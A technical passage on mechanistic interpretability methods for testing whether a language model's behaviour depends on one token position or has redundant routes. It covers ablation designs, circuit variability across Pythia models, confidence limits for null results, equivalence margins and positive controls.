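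The answer may be present before the reasoning starts. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), "Canberra" ranks first at the question mark from layer 25 of 34 in Gemma-3-4B-it, before the model has written "Australia". A direct route from the question to the answer is therefore possible, but decoding the answer at the question mark doesn't show that the model uses it.

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) restored states in models trained on written reasoning. It found a clearly serial pattern on one task, but no clear correspondence between individual tokens and the final answer on two others. Such a null result could mean that each token contributes a little, or that several tokens each hold the full answer.

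### Prompts that use different routes

Averaging can hide even clear effects. Suppose complete loss is a fall of 6 in the logit difference on every prompt, as in the earlier examples. The table shows three ways a model could use positions A and B.

| How the prompts behave | Mean damage, A ablated | Mean damage, B ablated | Mean damage, both | Damage on individual prompts (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
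| A and B each supply half on every prompt | 3 | 3 | 6 | all at (3, 3) |
| Half the prompts use only A, half only B | 3 | 3 | 6 | half at (6, 0), half at (0, 6) |
| Either is enough on half, both needed on half | 3 | 3 | 6 | half at (0, 0), half at (6, 6) |

All three models have the same averages, and the average interaction is zero in each. Restoring A or B alone doesn't separate them either, because the mean recovery is 50 percent in every row. But they have very different practical consequences. In the first model, someone monitoring only position A would see a partial signal on every prompt. In the second, they would see the full signal on half the prompts and nothing on the rest. In the third, overwriting A would stop the behaviour on half the prompts but not affect it on the others, which have a fully redundant route.

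A scatter plot with one point per prompt shows the difference, with damage from ablating A on the horizontal axis and damage from ablating B on the vertical axis. The first model produces one cluster in the middle, the second produces clusters near the ends of the two axes, and the third produces one at the origin and another at the top right. Real data will blur the clusters, but repeating both ablations with replacement states from different donor prompts helps separate noise from a real difference, because a prompt that depends on A alone should stay near (6, 0).

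Such mixtures seem to occur. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Franco and colleagues on indirect object identification in three small language models, where the circuits for individual prompts fell into families according to the prompt's wording. Averaging over several templates may therefore mean averaging over several routes, so it makes sense to colour the points in the scatter plot by template.

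### Matching positions across prompts

Averaging also requires positions to correspond. Suppose the bottleneck is always the last token of a name, but half the names end at position 5 and half at position 6. Averaging by position number then gives positions 5 and 6 about half the effect each, so a single bottleneck looks like two partial routes.

Haklay and colleagues solve this by dividing prompts into labelled spans, using what they call a schema. For example, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both belong to a span called "Subject", although they differ in length. To score a link between two spans, they add up the scores of all the token-level links between them and average over prompts.

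They also automated the labelling with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drafted three schemas from different samples of the data, merged them, and then assigned each prompt's tokens to spans. Telling Claude which tokens most influenced the model under study improved the results. On a task about years such as 1741, Claude first put all four digits in one span, but with this information it separated the first two digits from the last two, as human experts had done. Circuits that distinguished between spans matched the full model's behaviour with far fewer links than circuits that ignored position.

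Adding up a link's scores across positions can hide a bottleneck. A link with an effect of 6 at one position and 0 at nine others has a total of 6, while a link with an effect of 1 at all ten has a total of 10, so the sum ranks the diffuse link higher. In GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues compared ranking links by the sum over positions with ranking them by the largest single effect. The two rankings disagreed on 17.5 percent of the links in the top 1 percent, compared with 3.6 percent in a control.

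If the "Subject" span covers four tokens, a large effect could come from one token or from all four, so a candidate for a single-position bottleneck needs its own span. The spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt, so prompts that mention the city before the landmark would need a separate analysis.

### Different circuits that work equally well

Finding two different circuits for the same behaviour does not necessarily prove that a model has two routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what such differences mean. Their prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, so the model should predict the target next. They varied how common the words were and searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times under each of five conditions.

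In the largest model, two circuits from separate samples of the same kind of words shared on average only 38.5 percent of their combined links. Yet each circuit worked about as well on the other sample as on its own. Links that the search selected for only one type of word also helped with the other types, and 81 to 97 percent of the benefit carried over.

Finding circuits with different links doesn't show that the model could switch to one circuit after losing another. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed a circuit's links and kept everything else, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44 percent for the other six. The circuits differ in many links but seem to share the ones that matter. In the four larger models, the links selected in at least three of the five conditions accounted for at least 99 percent of the full circuit's advantage over the links common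 to all five.

Bayat Makou and colleagues consider three reasons why circuits can differ: the search is unstable, several small circuits describe the same computation, or the model has independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two explanations but leave the third open, and they note that testing it would require ablating multiple circuits. For a suspected bottleneck at one position, the relevant evidence would be a working circuit that avoids that position. Their circuits can't provide that evidence because the search kept or removed each link at all positions together.

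### What zero successes can rule out

Many claims that no second route exists rest on an intervention that never worked. When Ma and Rui replaced the newline's states in Gemma-3-12B, for example, none of the completions took the new rhyme. To see how large an effect such a result could miss, we can use the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. With zero successes in $n$ independent trials, its upper limit is

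$$p_{\text{upper}} = \frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 100 trials this gives 3.84/103.84, or 3.7 percent. The intervention could still work about once in 27 attempts. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 381 trials without a success.

Twenty completions of one prompt aren't 20 independent trials. If the newline has no influence on one couplet, it will probably have none the next time the model completes that couplet. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size,

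$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of completions per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between completions of the same prompt. The table applies the formula to five prompts with 20 completions each and no successes.

| Correlation within a prompt | Effective sample size | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 34 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 29% |
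| 1 | 5 | 43% |

These limits are rough, especially for the smallest samples, but the size of the change is clear. The correlation also can't be estimated from 100 zeros, since every prompt has the same result. The cautious choice is to treat each prompt as a single observation. Running 100 different prompts once each, instead of five prompts 20 times each, is better still.

With a continuous measure such as mitigation, a result that doesn't differ significantly from zero may come from an experiment too noisy to detect a real effect. To claim that a second route is absent, researchers should first choose an equivalence margin, the largest effect they are willing to ignore. They can then check whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within the margin, which corresponds to an equivalence test at the 5 percent level. For example, if the margin is 5 percent in either direction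 and ablating all the other positions gives a mean mitigation of 2 percent, the result supports the claim only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5 percent.

| Standard error | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.4 to 3.6% | yes | yes |
| 3 points | −2.9 to 6.9% | no | not established |

The first experiment finds a small effect and gives good evidence that it is negligible. The second finds no significant effect but can't rule out an effect larger than the margin. Researchers must set the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they could always choose one just wide enough to include the interval.

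A mean mitigation of 5 percent, even if it is within the margin, could come from a small loss on every prompt or from complete loss on one prompt in 20. If the aim is to monitor a dangerous behaviour, the margin should apply to the share of prompts with a bypass as well as to the mean.

It also helps to report the smallest effect that an experiment could reliably have found. Bayat Makou and colleagues calculate that their main test had an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and might have missed anything smaller. In their second task, results from the same sample of words are related, so they shuffled labels only within each sample, which left 216 possible arrangements.

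### An order for the tests

A researcher can combine the methods so that the simplest tests come first and each later one covers a weakness of those before it:

1. State the source, the candidate position, the range of layers, the measure and the margin. Match the other positions by role, and set aside prompts that played no part in choosing the candidate.
2. Ablate the candidate at each of the chosen layers. If the behaviour survives on some prompts, those prompts have another route.
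3. Ablate all the other positions together at each of those layers. If the behaviour weakens, the candidate doesn't carry everything the behaviour needs.
4. Cut the attention links through which later positions could read the source without going through the candidate. This should make no difference. If the candidate isn't the readout position, cutting the links from later positions to the candidate should remove the behaviour.
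5. Search for backups by ablating the candidate together with each other position, and then with larger groups. Look for positions that matter more once the candidate is gone, and for combinations that bring the behaviour back.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with another corruption. At least one should be neutral, so that it removes the original signal without supplying a competing one.

Steps 2 and 3 belong together because either can give a misleading result alone. Step 4 comes next because it leaves the candidate's state, and therefore its queries, in place. The search for backups takes the most runs, so it is hardly worth starting if an earlier step has already revealed a bypass.

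Each ablation also needs a random ablation of the same size for comparison. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), zeroing a selected set of heads lowered accuracy from 65.63 percent to zero. Zeroing random heads lowered it to 37.50 percent, so general damage could explain a large part of the loss. The reported accuracies are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a small test set. If the set had 32 problems, the upper confidence limit on the true accuracy would be 10.7 percent even with no correct answers.

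In step 6, a significant result with one corruption and a non-significant one with another don't prove that the corruptions have different effects. On a grammar task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits from one Pythia model did 1.9 percentage points better on the type of words used to find them. With zeros as the replacement, the advantage was 0.2 points and no longer significant, but a direct comparison of the two methods found no significant difference. Zeros also lowered the circuits' accuracy to 35 percent, which left less room for an advantage to appear.

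### A second route that the tests must find

A negative result is stronger evidence if the same tests can detect a second route that is known to exist. The easiest positive control is a prompt that mentions the source twice, such as "The Colosseum is famous. The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher first replaces the second mention with "It" and checks that the model still answers "Rome". If it does, the first mention is enough, and ablating the second mention's internal states should leave the answer intact.

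If replacement states from an Eiffel Tower prompt change the answer to "Paris", the competing landmark has overridden a working route and the test has produced a false bottleneck. If a neutral replacement also removes the answer, the ablation may be damaging later computation, and the researcher should resolve this before testing the real candidate.

The researcher can use the same prompts to check how sensitive the tests are. If the margin is 5 percent of prompts, the researcher could add the extra sentence to 10 of 200 prompts and see whether the analysis detects those 10. If it misses them, it can't support a claim that fewer than 5 percent of ordinary prompts have a bypass.

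Repeating a word creates a second source, which may be easier to find than a second collecting position. Training a model for the test gives more control. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue token, the model must copy a word from the prompt, and after another it must give an answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six, ablating attention in the upper three layers impaired only copying, while ablating the MLPs there impaired only the memorised rule. This check, done before the main analysis, confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model.

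The analysis then distinguished the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule worked almost equally well across samples, while the links specific to one rule did not help on the other. With six detections in six models, the lower 95 percent limit on the detection rate is still only 61 percent. The control also differs in structure from a redundant route, because each cue calls for only one rule. A closer match would be a model that can reach the same answer on the same prompt through either of two positions. Researchers could train one with the method of *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, which disabled one route on a random half of the examples.
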